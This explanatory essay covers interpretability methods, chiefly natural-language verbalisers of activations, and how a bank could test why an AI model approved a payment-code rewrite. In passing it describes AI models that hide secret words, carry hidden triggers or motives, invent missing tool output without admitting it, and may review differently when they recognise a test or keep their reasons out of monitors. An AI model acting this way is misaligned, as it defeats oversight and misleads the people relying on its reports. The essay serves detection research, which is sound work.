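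An edit that has no effect is hard to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation in the rhyme experiment, instead of adding a direction to it, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The edit on Opus may have been at the wrong layer, or the plan may have been spread over several tokens.

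The reconstruction may also leave out whatever matters for behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes experiments in which two small models judged ethical dilemmas, with and without a suggestion in the prompt that the person telling the story was in the wrong. The researchers trained small modules to edit a model's activations so that it would act as if the suggestion were there. Closely matching the activations, they found, might not be enough to reproduce the behaviour, and training the modules to match the model's outputs worked better. Natural language autoencoders learn to match activations, so a bank that edited "the tests passed" to "the tests failed" and still got an approval couldn't conclude that the tests were irrelevant.

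### Agreement between methods

If two methods give the same reading, the bank should have more confidence in it, but how much more depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the approval rests on the test report, and let $A$ and $B$ be the events that two methods each say so. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid A,B)}{P(\lnot H \mid A,B)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)} \times \frac{P(A \mid H)}{P(A \mid \lnot H)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A,H)}{P(B \mid A,\lnot H)}$$

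Say the bank starts with a 20% belief in $H$, or odds of 1 to 4. Each method points to the test report in 80% of cases where $H$ is true and 20% of cases where it is false. If the first method points to the test report, it multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the bank's belief to 50%. If the second method also points to the report and makes its mistakes independently, it multiplies the odds by 4 again and the belief rises to 80%. But if the second method always gives the same answer as the first, it multiplies the odds by 1 and the belief stays at 50%.

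Many methods for reading models could make the same mistakes. Contrast-consistent search and the principal-component method both tend to find whatever stands out most, so both can pick out the same irrelevant feature. A probe and a verbaliser that use the same activation could both mistake "looks like typical code" for "sound". The autoencoders for Claude have another source of shared mistakes, because a Claude model wrote the summaries for their warm start and Claude models did much of the grading. If Claude models are biased towards a certain kind of explanation, the verbaliser could produce it and the grader could accept it even when it is wrong.

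Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between the verbaliser's texts and the features from sparse autoencoders, though it was hard to measure because the texts were often more specific. The agreement is useful evidence because a sparse autoencoder is a much simpler calculation, with less room to add things the activation doesn't contain, as a verbaliser can. A sparse autoencoder may instead miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the two methods are likely to make some different mistakes, even though both depend on the model's activations.

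Evidence from outside the activations is better still. For example, researchers investigating Opus 4.6's Russian replies found faulty examples in its training data, and a mistake by the verbaliser could not have put them there.

When methods disagree, one of them may still be right. In the audits of the model with the hidden motive, the sparse autoencoder found no feature for reward-model bias, but the verbaliser was right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words even when simpler methods can detect it. If the bank acted only when every method agreed, it would miss any problem that only one method can find.

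### Checking the payment approval

The bank could train one copy of its model to approve any change that passed the tests, and another to look for a particular kind of fault in the code. It would then check whether the verbaliser's texts distinguish the two copies on new changes. If the texts mention the tests equally often for both, the bank has its own version of the "book" problem and should ignore such mentions.

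Next, it could show the original model several versions of the rewrite in a safe environment:

| Version | If the approval rests on the tests | If it rests on tracing the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Original code, tests passed | Approve | Approve |
| Original code, no test report | Probably don't approve | Approve |
| Added fault that the tests miss, tests passed | Approve | Reject, if tracing finds the fault |

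A model that required both a good report and sound code would approve only the first version. The results would give the bank labels for the model's reason, which its accounts could never provide. The bank could also use these labels to check the verbaliser, whose texts should emphasise the tests more when an approval depends on them.

For the test report, the bank might not need the verbaliser, since the experiment is a better way to answer the question. The verbaliser would still be useful for suggesting other reasons to test. For example, if its texts kept mentioning the senior programmer who wrote the change, the staff could remove the name and see whether the model's output changes.

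If the bank also edits "passed" to "failed" in the texts, the effect should be larger than that of a random direction of the same size. Editing an irrelevant detail, such as the date, would be another good control. The bank could also compare the result with a trace of the model's computation and with the log of which files the model opened. The log is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on the activations.

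If these checks all pointed to the test report, the bank would have a strong case for holding the release. Showing that the approval was safe would be much harder, because the model might recognise the altered versions as tests and review them more carefully than usual, and the verbaliser might not reveal this.

Another problem is choosing how many tokens to describe together. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens before describing them, so that long transcripts would need fewer descriptions. Secret words became steadily harder to find as the average covered more tokens, because they showed up mainly at one point in the transcript. Averaging helped in another test, in which a tool was broken and the model invented the missing information without admitting it. Signs of the invention ran through the whole invented passage, and the descriptions revealed it more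 often as the average covered more tokens, until the average extended beyond the passage. The bank wouldn't know which of these cases its model's reason resembled, so it wouldn't know how many tokens to average.

None of these experiments measured how often a reading misses a bad reason in work as large as the payment rewrite, or tested a model that had learned to keep its reasons out of a verbaliser's texts. The secret-keeping models had learned to hide words from users, which doesn't require changing how they represent those words internally. The investigations of real misbehaviour that Lindsey describes also lack an answer key. For now, a reading that finds no bad reason gives the bank little justification for skipping further checks on the payment code.
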